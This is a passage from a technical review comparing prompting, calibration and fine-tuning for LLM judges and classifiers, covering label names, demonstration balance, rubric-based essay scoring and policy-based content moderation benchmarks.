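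The short CLINC150 prompt had room for examples of only about a quarter of the labels. The test had the same number of cases for each label, so a model that returned only labels from its examples would have scored about 25% at most. The tested model scored 70%, so it must have got many cases right from the meaning of the label names.

### Labels missing from the examples

A model can fail to give the correct label when that label is missing from its examples. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights and no chat training. Liu gave them eight short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labelled "dog" or "cat". The models labelled 51% to 86% of new dog descriptions correctly when the example labels were mixed, but at most 12% when all eight were "cat". Including one "dog" label among the eight raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 0% to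 42%.

Liu concludes that the models treat the labels they have seen as the only permitted answers. In a second test, which used five nonsense words as labels, including "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that the models retrieve labels instead of working out the task. However, a person who had seen only nonsense answers would probably also answer with a nonsense word.

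A judge shown only examples of accepted answers may accept almost everything. Chat models also had this problem when Liu gave them examples without the usual chat format. Adding that format reduced the difference between mixed and uniform labels to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but its effect varied between model families.

When there are too many labels to give an example of each, the prompt can still list their names. The BANKING77 prompt in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) lists every category name before the examples and instructs the model to choose only from that list. The 77 short names probably take a few hundred tokens, far fewer than an example of each would.

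Fine-tuning has no such limit on space, but it still needs labelled examples for every category. Ten examples for each BANKING77 category make 770. *RuleChef* (2026) cites an accuracy of 86% to 87% for small models fine-tuned on that many in 2021. It also reports more than 98% for Kimi-K2, a large chat model, prompted directly. The Kimi-K2 test covered only 25 of the 77 categories, so the two results don't show which method is better.

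Some fine-tuned classifiers have one output for each label and return the label with the highest score instead of writing an answer, so they can't invent a label or leave one off the list. *DeepOpen* (2026) reached 94.1% on BANKING77 this way, in the best of three runs, with a model of about 400 million weights. It reached 98.0% on CLINC150 with four such models combined, but the test left out the requests that belong to no category. The advantage of fixed outputs is small for most judges, which choose among two to five verdicts, but a judge that must also name the type of error in each answer may need dozens of labels.

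### Names of labels

A label name such as "reject" gives a chat model most of the information it needs before it sees an example. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.88 when the labels are "accept" and "reject". If the user renames them "foo" and "bar", the names no longer indicate which verdict is which, and the probability falls to 0.5. If the user instead swaps "accept" and "reject", it falls to 0.12. The starting loss in fine-tuning is then 0.13 with the ordinary names, 0.69 with the nonsense names and 2.12 with the swapped ones.

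Fine-tuning can lower the loss from any of these starting points, but with uninformative names it has to use some of the training labels to teach the model what each name means. A prompted model must work this out from the examples each time. Swapped names are the hardest case for it, as the experiments with flipped labels showed. *Learn to Select* (2025) tested both uninformative and swapped names on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and found that they could affect the model's results substantially. It suggests that reversed labels conflict more directly with the text in sentiment tasks than in tasks that separate subjective from objective sentences, where the distinction is subtler.

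Training can make a model better at learning unfamiliar label names. In 2023, Wei and colleagues trained models on many tasks whose labels they had replaced with random symbols, so the models had to learn from the examples in the prompt. According to *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, this raised a 540-billion-parameter model's score on 11 text tasks from 82.2% to 84.4%. The gain was small, perhaps because the model could already infer most of what it needed from ordinary label names.

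Numeric labels convey that 5 is higher than 4, but not how good an answer must be to earn a 5 from a particular group of raters. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, experts gave about 85% of summaries the top mark of 5 for fluency. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, found that Qwen2.5 7B missed the experts' average fluency rating by 1.7 points when it judged without examples.

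Correcting the judge's probabilities afterwards removed much of this mismatch without teaching the judge anything about fluency. The correction, Dirichlet calibration, computes new probabilities from weighted sums of the logarithms of the old ones. Lyu and colleagues measured the mismatch by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. For fluency, the distance fell from 0.79 to 0.29. When 85% of ratings are 5s, a correction can greatly reduce the distance by moving most of the probability to 5, even if it doesn't help the judge tell good summaries from bad ones.

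### Order on a rating scale

The usual SFT loss treats every wrong rating alike because it depends only on the probability of the right label. Suppose the human rating is 5 and two judges each give 5 a probability of 0.6. If one judge puts the remaining 0.4 on 4 and the other puts it on 1, the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, for both.

The ranked probability score takes the order into account. For a scale with K ratings, it is

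RPS = Σ (F(k) − I(k))², summed over k from 1 to K − 1

F(k) is the total probability the judge gives to ratings of k or lower, and I(k) is 1 if the human rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. In the example, I(k) is 0 for ratings 1 to 4. For the first judge, F(k) is 0 for ratings 1 to 3 and 0.4 for rating 4, so its score is 0.4², or 0.16. For the second judge, F(k) is 0.4 for all four ratings, so its score is 4 × 0.16, or 0.64. Lower is better, so training on this score penalises the distant mistake four times as heavily.

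The score also works well when raters disagree. If three people give an answer 3, 4 and 4, a majority label records only the 4. Training on all three ratings pushes the judge towards a probability of one third for 3 and two thirds for 4. A user can then see that opinions differed and still calculate an average.

### Human-Residual Steering

Lyu and colleagues used this score to train a judge to match the spread of human ratings. Their method, Human-Residual Steering, leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts its internal state at a single layer:

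h′ = h + αVa

Here h is the vector the layer computes at the end of the prompt. V holds a few directions in which the method can move h, eight on most benchmarks, and α sets the overall size of the change. A small linear formula computes the coefficients in a for each case from h and the judge's original logits for the ratings. The model's remaining layers then turn h′ into new rating probabilities. Training adjusts only V and the formula.

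They tested the method on 14 sets of human judgements. Eleven had ordered ratings, and three had unordered labels, for which they used the ordinary loss. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first column of numbers is the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human ratings. The second and third give the average RPS on seven five-point benchmarks, first after training on the same benchmark and then after training on a different one. Lower is better in all three columns.

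| Method | Distance, 14 benchmarks | RPS, same benchmark | RPS, different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.565 | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.473 | 0.850 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.450 | 0.786 |

Fine-tuning matched the human ratings best, but it trained about 10 million parameters, while steering trained at most 115,000. Dirichlet calibration gave most of the improvement over the original judge, and it needs only the judge's rating probabilities. Steering requires access to the model's internal state, which many providers don't allow.

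The loss that respects order, RPS, accounts for a small part of the gain. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same steering method with the ordinary loss, the average distance on the 11 ordered benchmarks was 0.389, compared with 0.370 with RPS. Training with RPS did better in 39 of 42 comparisons across four judges, so the advantage is consistent. But on Qwen2.5 7B it lowered the RPS score by only 0.002 on average. A chat model has already learned the order of the numbers, which may be why the ordinary loss does nearly as well.

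All three methods did much worse when applied to a different benchmark, although they still improved on the original judge. Steering got worse by the most, perhaps because its adjustments depend on the model's internal representation of each case. Steering did transfer well from SummEval's fluency ratings to the same benchmark's ratings of factual consistency, where it scored 0.201, compared with 0.199 after training on consistency itself. But experts gave a 5 about 85% of the time on both criteria, so a judge that had learned only that frequency could have transferred well too.

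The best method also depended on the number of labeled training items. With 100 items, Dirichlet calibration had the lowest error on one of two rating benchmarks, and steering had the lowest on the other. On a sentiment task with about 1,000 items, fine-tuning clearly outperformed both. These counts exclude the full validation sets that Lyu and colleagues used to choose settings.

None of their prompts contained demonstrations, so the results don't show how well examples would teach the scale. In-context learning has no loss to modify, but the user can show examples from across the scale, like the perfect, average and failed essays that worked well for grading German, and rely on the model to fill in the ratings between them.

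### Balance in the prompt

Even a judge with two familiar labels can make mistakes if one label dominates its examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* with a Llama 3.1 8B judge that compared a model's answers to questions about videos with reference answers. The judge saw only text and returned "yes" (accept) or "no" (reject), whichever had the higher logit. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four demonstrations in the judge's prompt.

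Two people labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, and another language model settled the rest. By these labels, 56.5% of the answers were acceptable on the NExT-QA dataset and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The table shows the share the judge accepted, followed by its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections out of 200.

| Demonstrations labelled "yes" | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
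|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

With three "yes" labels, the judge accepted 29.5 and 19.5 points more answers than people did. With three "no" labels, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs. Judged by acceptance rate, the video model would have appeared to improve greatly, although its answers had not changed.

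Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the judge made 73 mistakes on NExT-QA with three "yes" labels and between 63 and 82 with the other sets. With three "yes" labels, it made fewer wrong rejections but more wrong acceptances. Balanced examples fixed the acceptance rate, but the individual verdicts were still unreliable. Kappa with the human labels was between 0.17 and 0.36 across all the conditions tested, while the two people agreed with each other at about 0.69.

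Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect ran in one direction because the judge already leaned towards accepting. Extra "yes" labels would then add to that lean, while extra "no" labels would first have to cancel it. The table gives this explanation little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. The same result would follow if many answers had log-odds just below the threshold for acceptance and few had log-odds just above it. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the logits, which could have settled the question.

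The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one small judge and includes only one set of demonstrations with three "yes" labels. Both datasets used that same set of four demonstrations, so something else about it could have caused the jump. It also had a different mix of question types from the other sets. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix could not explain so large a change, because measured accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. A second set with three "yes" labels and the usual mix would be a better test. No set had four "no" labels, so a stronger skew toward "no" might still make the judge too strict.

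Results with a single demonstration also depended heavily on which one it was. On the full NExT-QA test set, the video model's measured accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that the judge accepted, ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five choices of demonstration. With the first choice alone, a demonstration would have appeared to add 16 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which could easily have been chance. Both the judge and the video model saw the demonstration in these runs, so some of the variation may reflect real changes in the video model's answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four choices of demonstrations.

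### Correcting a lean in the prompt

A user can also correct a judge's probabilities after it has read a skewed prompt. Contextual calibration runs the prompt with the case left blank to estimate its bias towards each label. Gundem and colleagues describe two later methods for estimating this bias. Domain-context calibration replaces the blank with random text from the same subject area and averages over several attempts. Batch calibration averages the judge's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled cases.

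Suppose a judge shown three "yes" demonstrations gives a new answer a 70% chance of "yes", or log-odds of 0.85. Each method subtracts the log-odds of its own estimate of the judge's lean. The figures below are invented to show how much the choice of method can change the result.

| Method | Estimated probability of "yes" from the prompt | Log-odds to subtract | Corrected probability of "yes" | Verdict |
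|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | accept |
| Domain-context calibration | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.48 | reject |
| Batch calibration | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.37 | reject |

Batch calibration uses real cases, which is an advantage, but it can wrongly attribute a high rate of "yes" verdicts to bias from the prompt when most of the answers are good. If 80% of the answers in the batch deserve a "yes", an unbiased judge would also give "yes" an average probability of about 0.80. The correction would then make it reject answers it had correctly accepted. A few dozen human labels from the same batch would show whether this was happening.

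Gundem and colleagues' own method, supervised calibration, instead learns a multiplier and a shift from the labels in the prompt. Across nine classification datasets and three chat models with about 7 billion weights, it raised macro-F1 by an average of 11.1 points over the uncorrected model and 7.1 points over batch calibration. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' individual scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms. The prompts contained 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. The method was slower than simpler corrections because it averages over several shorter prompts. With four demonstrations, it took 23 to 135 seconds to classify 256 cases, compared with about 10.5 seconds for the simpler corrections.

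Supervised calibration could still fail in the situation that Ahmad and colleagues tested. If three of the four labels are "yes", the method may learn that "yes" is usually right. Gundem and colleagues warn that unrepresentative labels in the prompt can make the method reinforce a bias. Corrections also have limits when the skew is extreme. In Liu's experiments, calibration still left a 40-point gap between prompts whose labels were all the same and prompts with mixed labels. Choosing balanced demonstrations avoids much of the problem without extra work.

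### Skewed labels in training

Fine-tuning teaches a judge how common each label is in the training data. If 75% of the training labels are "accept" and an answer gives no useful evidence, the loss is lowest when the judge gives "accept" a probability of 0.75. That is right if people will also accept 75% of future answers. If they will accept only half, the judge's log-odds for "accept" are too high by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. An "accept" probability of 0.60 should then be 0.33.

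The user can subtract the 1.10 from every verdict, or give the rarer label more weight during training. Both remedies work best with enough examples of the rarer label to show what distinguishes it. With only one or two such examples, the judge may learn to give the common label every time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, compared the two methods under skewed labels, using the same models and the same 16 examples. On three two-label tasks, the largest model, GPT-J (about 6 billion weights), had a macro-F1 after fine-tuning of 52.4 with balanced labels and 34.3 with the most skewed ones. With the examples in its prompt instead, it scored 52.5 with balanced labels and 53.5 with skewed ones. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores about 33 on a two-label task with equally common labels, so the fine-tuned models had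 probably almost stopped using one of the labels.

Wang and colleagues conclude that imbalance matters little to prompting, which seems to contradict Ahmad and colleagues. But GPT-J scored close to random guessing, which gets about 50 on a balanced two-label task, so a skewed prompt could hardly make it worse. Macro-F1 can also hide which label the model wrongly favors. The result suggests that fine-tuning on 16 badly skewed labels is a poor idea, but it doesn't show that such labels wouldn't harm a capable prompted judge.

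### Wrong labels

Wang and colleagues also replaced some of the labels with wrong ones chosen at random. The table shows GPT-J's average macro-F1 on six classification tasks, again with the same 16 examples for both methods.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 25% | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 75% | 30.5 | 30.9 |
| 100% | 25.4 | 29.4 |

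Wrong labels lowered scores almost equally under prompting and fine-tuning until every label was wrong. Wang and colleagues report that prompting was less sensitive to mistakes on all three models, but the difference was large only on the two smaller ones, both versions of GPT-2. The smallest model scored 37.9 when prompted with correct labels and 47.1 when fine-tuned on them. With every label wrong, it scored about 29 either way, so prompting lost less largely because it had gained less from the correct labels.

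These models are far weaker than current chat models, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a modern judge would respond. A stronger model has learned more about the task and may ignore an obvious labeling mistake. But larger models are also better at following unusual labels, so they could be more likely to copy a mistake that looks like a deliberate rule. Labels are easier to check in a short prompt because one person can read every example before using it.

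Training the stored form of a prompt may also help. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) starts from the key and value vectors that a model computes for its demonstrations, then adjusts them by gradient descent while leaving the weights fixed. This gave better results than ordinary prompting when up to 75% of the labels were wrong. One of its two benchmarks was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Replacing 75% of the answers with randomly chosen wrong ones makes all four options equally likely, so the labels give no information about which answer is right. Any accuracy above 25% must then come from the model's earlier training.

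## Judgements with a written standard

A user who can put the standard into words may be able to skip the work of choosing, balancing and checking examples. Social media companies write policies on what people may post, exam boards write marking schemes, and political scientists write codebooks that define each category of text. A chat model can read any of these documents in its prompt. If the document settles nearly every case, the user needs labels only to test the judge.

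In most comparisons so far, models trained on a thousand or more labels have beaten models given only the written standard. Prompting with the standard has worked best where labels were scarce or where the trained model had learned a different policy.

### Deciding whether content breaks a policy

A traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples. It isn't given the policy it enforces, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that instead receive the policy and the content together, reason about both, and return a verdict.

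OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the test results. Each model received several written policies at once, and its answer for a text counted as correct only if its verdicts under all the policies matched the reference labels. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and the general chat model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The scores look low because the test is strict. A judge that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent mistakes, would score 48%.

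The larger model is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 32.5% on the same test. Fine-tuning therefore made the model much better at applying policies from its prompt. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal model, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI therefore needed to collect labels, but a company that downloads the open models can apply its own policy without any.

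OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform these models. It gives no scores for those classifiers, so the size of the gap is unknown.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap on a different policy, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for both prompting and fine-tuning. Twenty moderators had sorted 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network RedNote into four levels of risk, based on how far each post set men and women against each other. Scores are average recall, the share of posts at each level that the model labelled correctly, averaged over the four levels. Guessing would score 25%. The model scored 50% with the policy in its prompt and no examples. It scored 65% with examples retrieved from a library of 40,000 labelled posts, though it is unclear whether that prompt also contained the policy. Fine-tuning on 40,000 labelled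 posts, with the policy in the training prompts, raised the score to 77%.

Few users have 40,000 labels. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked whether a modest number of examples could replace a written policy. Using posts from the social network Bluesky, they compared a prompt of about 3,000 words, assembled from Bluesky's policy, with a prompt containing ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts. Neither approach involved training.

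They scored the verdicts by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) with recall (here, the share of rule-breaking posts that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47 respectively, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42. Only about 27 of the posts broke the rules, so these differences are too small to show which approach is better. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

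Some of the examples may have taught a different standard from the one in the test, which would have put them at a disadvantage. Their labels came from Bluesky's system, and when the researchers reviewed 1,000 posts it had flagged, they judged only 84% to be unsafe. The results above come from using posts typical of each violation as examples. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review did much worse, because they led the models to flag too many posts.

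### Scoring essays and short answers

Exam boards usually measure agreement on scores by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa that takes account of how far apart two scores are:

QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

O(i, j) is the share of answers that received score i from the human and j from the judge, and E(i, j) is the share expected if the two had scored independently. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

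Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, used this measure on short answers that American schoolchildren wrote to ten exam questions in science and reading. The prompted judge, GPT-4.1, received the rubric and, as demonstrations, ten random answers for each possible score. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with and without the rubric in its input.

| Scorer | Labelled answers per question | Rubric | QWK, all ten questions | QWK, two literature questions |
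|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 30 to 40 in each prompt | yes | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 1,024 to 1,459 | no | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 1,024 to 1,459 | yes | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Second human scorer | none | yes | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning also used another 254 to 379 labels per question to decide when to stop training. Even without the rubric, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4.1 on all ten questions. GPT-4.1 is presumably much larger, so size can't explain the result. BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, reached 0.75 after training on the same answers.

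*Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) found a narrower gap. Seven graduate students had rated 500 school essays on six skills, such as using counterarguments, with five levels for each. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles weighted kappa. GPT-5 scored 0.49 with the rubric alone and 0.54 with a few examples added. Whether it got one, three or five examples made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 350 of the essays with the rubric in its input, scored 0.61.

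The averages hid the fine-tuned model's failure on one skill, evaluating the strength of evidence. The raters had put 73% of the essays at the same level, and the model learned to give that level every time. It was right on about 78% of the test essays, but its alpha was only 0.23. Only 14 essays were at the second-highest level and 2 at the top, so the model had almost no examples from which to learn the difference.

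Neither of these studies prompted the model it fine-tuned. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) did, again with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and essays on critical thinking. Compared with prompting without examples, fine-tuning raised alpha from 0.25 to 0.35 and F1 from 0.22 to 0.35, but accuracy only from 37.2% to 39.9%. Much of the gain seems to have come from the model learning to use the whole range of scores, which a few well-chosen examples in the prompt might also have taught it.

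### Sorting texts by a codebook

Codebooks tend to have more labels than marking schemes, which leaves fewer training examples for each label. In *LTG at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, Rønningstad and Negi (2025) used news articles in five languages and a codebook of 22 roles that a person or organisation can play in a story, such as peacemaker, saboteur or scapegoat. GPT-4o was given the article and the label definitions, with no examples. XLM-R, a small multilingual model, was fine-tuned on up to 5,253 labels and was given only the sentences around each name.

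The table shows micro-F1, which pools the verdicts for all 22 roles, as a percentage.

| Language | Labels in that language | XLM-R, that language's labels | XLM-R, all 5,253 labels | GPT-4o, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 366 | 0.0 | 52.3 | 34.7 |
| Bulgarian | 625 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 39.0 |
| English | 686 | 8.8 | 29.7 | 37.0 |
| Portuguese | 1,245 | 44.8 | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| Hindi | 2,331 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 36.9 |
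| All | 5,253 | – | 46.8 | 41.8 |

With a few hundred labels for 22 roles, XLM-R learned almost nothing, and GPT-4o beat it in every language without using any labels. With all the labels pooled, XLM-R scored higher than GPT-4o overall, though not in English or Bulgarian. This lead also depended on giving XLM-R the right sentences, because it can read only the first 512 tokens of an article. When it was given the whole article, its score dropped by about 9 points, to below GPT-4o's.

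Rønningstad and Negi also fine-tuned two chat models on the same labels and were surprised by the low scores, 31.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.5 for Mistral 7B. But these models had a harder task. They had to give the roles of every marked name in an article in response to a single prompt, while GPT-4o and XLM-R handled one name at a time. The low scores may be due more to the prompt than to the training.

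Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, had far more labelled texts. They sorted laws, speeches and news reports into the 21 policy topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks the issues governments focus on. A large version of XLM-R, fine-tuned on 150,661 texts, outperformed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which were given one example or none. Because of the cost, the test used only 500 texts for the chat models. Those models are also several generations old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

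### Does a clear rubric make labels unnecessary?

A rubric may not capture the standard, the model may not apply it as the labellers did, and borderline cases may not be rare. Each of these problems occurs often enough to weaken the case for relying on a rubric.

Rubrics often don't fully capture the intended standard until people have tried them on real cases. Peczuh and colleagues started from a published description of critical thinking with three levels and had to add two more below them. When raters disagreed about the first essays, the researchers revised the wording, for instance to clarify what counts as citing a source. On one skill, separating facts from opinions, the first four raters fell just short of the target for agreement, mostly because they hadn't seen the source material given to students. On this skill, three later raters who trained with the final rubric agreed well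 with the first group (average weighted kappa 0.82).

The written standard may also differ from the one the labellers use. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues substituted those of a commercial moderation service that Bluesky uses for some of its labels. Compared with short definitions of each label, these rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

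Labelled examples can help find such gaps. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model scores a sample of essays, revises the rubric and checks the new version against held-out human scores. The procedure used 200 labelled essays, 100 for the revisions and 100 for the checks, although the final judge reads only the rubric.

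In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), adding a rubric brought Claude, GPT and Llama models closer to expert scores, but a full rubric improved QWK by less than 0.01 over a simplified one. A Gemini model gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed, which moved it further from the experts. These findings seem to conflict with the Bluesky results. This may be because Bluesky's details include exceptions that a model couldn't guess, whereas a longer description of a good essay may add little that it doesn't already know.

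Kim and colleagues offer evidence on where the model and the markers disagree. Their method, AnalyticScore, has GPT-4.1 list 15 statements that students commonly make when answering a question. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checks whether each new answer contains each statement fully, partly or not at all. A logistic regression for ordered scores learns from the human labels how much each statement should count. AnalyticScore averaged a QWK of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4.1 with the rubric and examples. The models could evidently find much of the relevant content, and the system learned from the labels how the markers valued it. Splitting the task into small questions may also have helped. The result resembles that in *JudgeProfile*, where learned weights generally did better than a rubric that listed the same attributes.

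Fine-tuned models gained little from also reading the rubric. Adding it to their input raised QWK by 0.02 in Kim and colleagues' study and alpha by 0.007 in Peczuh and colleagues'. The models had already learned nearly everything useful in the rubric from hundreds of labels or more, whereas reading the rubric had not made up for missing labels in the other models.

Comparing a model's scores with held-out human scores is the natural way to test whether it applies a standard as people do, but the result holds only for texts like those in the test. One example is the judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), which rated stories from 1 to 5 on five defined qualities, including authenticity and empathy. The researchers had 97 stories with human ratings. They drew demonstrations from a fifth of these, tried prompts with 5, 7 or 10 demonstrations,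 and compared the judge's ratings with people's on the remaining stories. The best combination of models and prompts reached a rank correlation of 0.64, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same stories to choose the combination.

They then used this judge on 60 new pairs of stories, each with one by a model trained to reason and one by a model without that training. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs, while seven human readers gave the reasoning models 55% of their votes. On the pairs from DeepSeek's models, the judge chose the reasoning model's story 95% of the time and the readers chose it 43% of the time. The readers agreed with one another so little (an alpha of 0.07) that no judge could have matched them all, but they clearly did not share the judge's near-unanimous preference.

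The judge rated the reasoning models higher by an average of only 0.4 points. Even a small difference like this becomes a large majority of wins when the higher rating decides each pair. The preference was partly correlated with sentence length, so the judge may have been responding to a style that was less common in the stories used to check it.

Borderline cases are the remaining difficulty. Two human reviewers agreed well on the Bluesky posts as a whole, with a kappa of 0.81. Majumdar and colleagues then asked two reviewers whether Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, and kappa fell to 0.27. One such post contained a crude sexual insult about Christ. Gemma labelled it as intolerance, because it attacked a religion, and Qwen labelled it as rude. One reviewer accepted both answers, and the other preferred Gemma's.

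The models' explanations suggest that such disagreements come from which rule each model applies. The two models cited much the same parts of the policy when they agreed, but their citations diverged when they disagreed. For posts on the line between rude and safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. More text can't resolve this unless it states which rule takes priority. A labelled example can at least show which rule prevailed in a particular case.

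Borderline cases can also be rare among all posts but common among those a judge flags. In the random sample, Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55, so it caught about 18 of the 27 posts that broke the rules and wrongly flagged about 15 safe ones. Those 15 were 1.5% of the safe posts but nearly half of its flags.

Someone with no labels, or a few hundred spread over 22 categories, will therefore usually do better with a written rubric and a strong chat model than with training. With a thousand or more labels for one question, training is the better choice, judging by the exam results. In between, the user can test the rubric on some of the labelled examples and add a few that the model misjudges to the prompt as demonstrations.

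### When the policy changes

The strongest practical argument for a written standard is that the user can edit it, while changing a fine-tuned judge requires new labels and another training run. OpenAI reports that it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a new product with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

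Lu and colleagues tested a policy change on their 50,000 posts. Experts added four exemptions, including one for factual posts about an individual that don't generalise to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The fine-tuned model's average recall fell from 77% to 66%, about what one would expect if it kept applying the old policy. Such a model would lose around 15 points on changed posts it used to get right and regain a few where an old mistake happened to match the new label.

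The model with the policy in its prompt fell from 50% to 46%, so the fine-tuned model remained well ahead. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they added the new exemptions to the prompt. The prompted model may therefore also have been using the old policy, so this isn't a fair test of editing a prompt.

Their own system hardly declined, going from 84% to 83%. It converts each post into a structured summary, finds the 16 most similar posts in the library of 40,000, and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. After the policy change, the researchers updated the labels of the affected posts in the library, and the new labels took effect without retraining. Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on the new labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done if they had. The system depends on a large library. With 1,000 labelled posts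 instead of 40,000, its macro-F1 fell from 84 to 64.

Training on one policy can even make a model worse at following another. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a moderation model that Meta fine-tuned on its own list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with Meta's list in its prompt and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general chat model that the researchers treat as its base, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

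Some developers try to avoid this by training on many policies, so that the model learns to follow whichever one is in its prompt. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 54 million examples, and reports an F1 of 0.913 on a test of detailed safety categories. Majumdar and colleagues found that the model flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts and had an F1 of 0.13 on them, compared with 0.35 for a general Mistral model. It did about as well as the general model on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, so its main weakness was false alarms on ordinary posts.

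Reading a policy for every verdict takes more computation than running a small classifier, but a written policy is often much shorter than a set of examples. On Bluesky posts, Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower with examples in its prompt than with the full policy, largely because the examples contained images. Reasoning also adds computation, and in some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total.

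OpenAI reduces the computation needed by combining the two approaches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers pick out the content that needs checking, and Safety Reasoner applies the current policy to it. The classifiers only have to recognise the subject, so OpenAI can change what the policy allows without retraining them.

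## Judgements with no written standard

A rubric can include only what its writers can put into words. Journal editors, grant panels and hiring committees routinely rank cases without being able to fully explain why one is better than another. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. A judge has to learn at least part of a tacit standard from labelled examples.

Experts also disagree about these cases, so any one label is a poor guide to the standard. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a review of 48 studies of journal peer review in which referees agreed at a kappa of only 0.17.

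Gong and colleagues used thousands of labels to train models to judge research ideas, and compared them with models prompted without any labelled examples. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) put labelled research proposals in the prompt but trained no model. Even together, the two studies don't directly compare fine-tuning with in-context examples, but they show what each method can do.

### Labels from journals

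Gong and colleagues took their labels from academic journals. Each field has a rough hierarchy of journals, and editors and referees decide which papers each journal publishes. With help from experts in each field, the researchers sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, for example, the *Academy of Management Journal* is exceptional and the *Journal of Business and Psychology* is limited. Each paper was labelled with its journal's tier.

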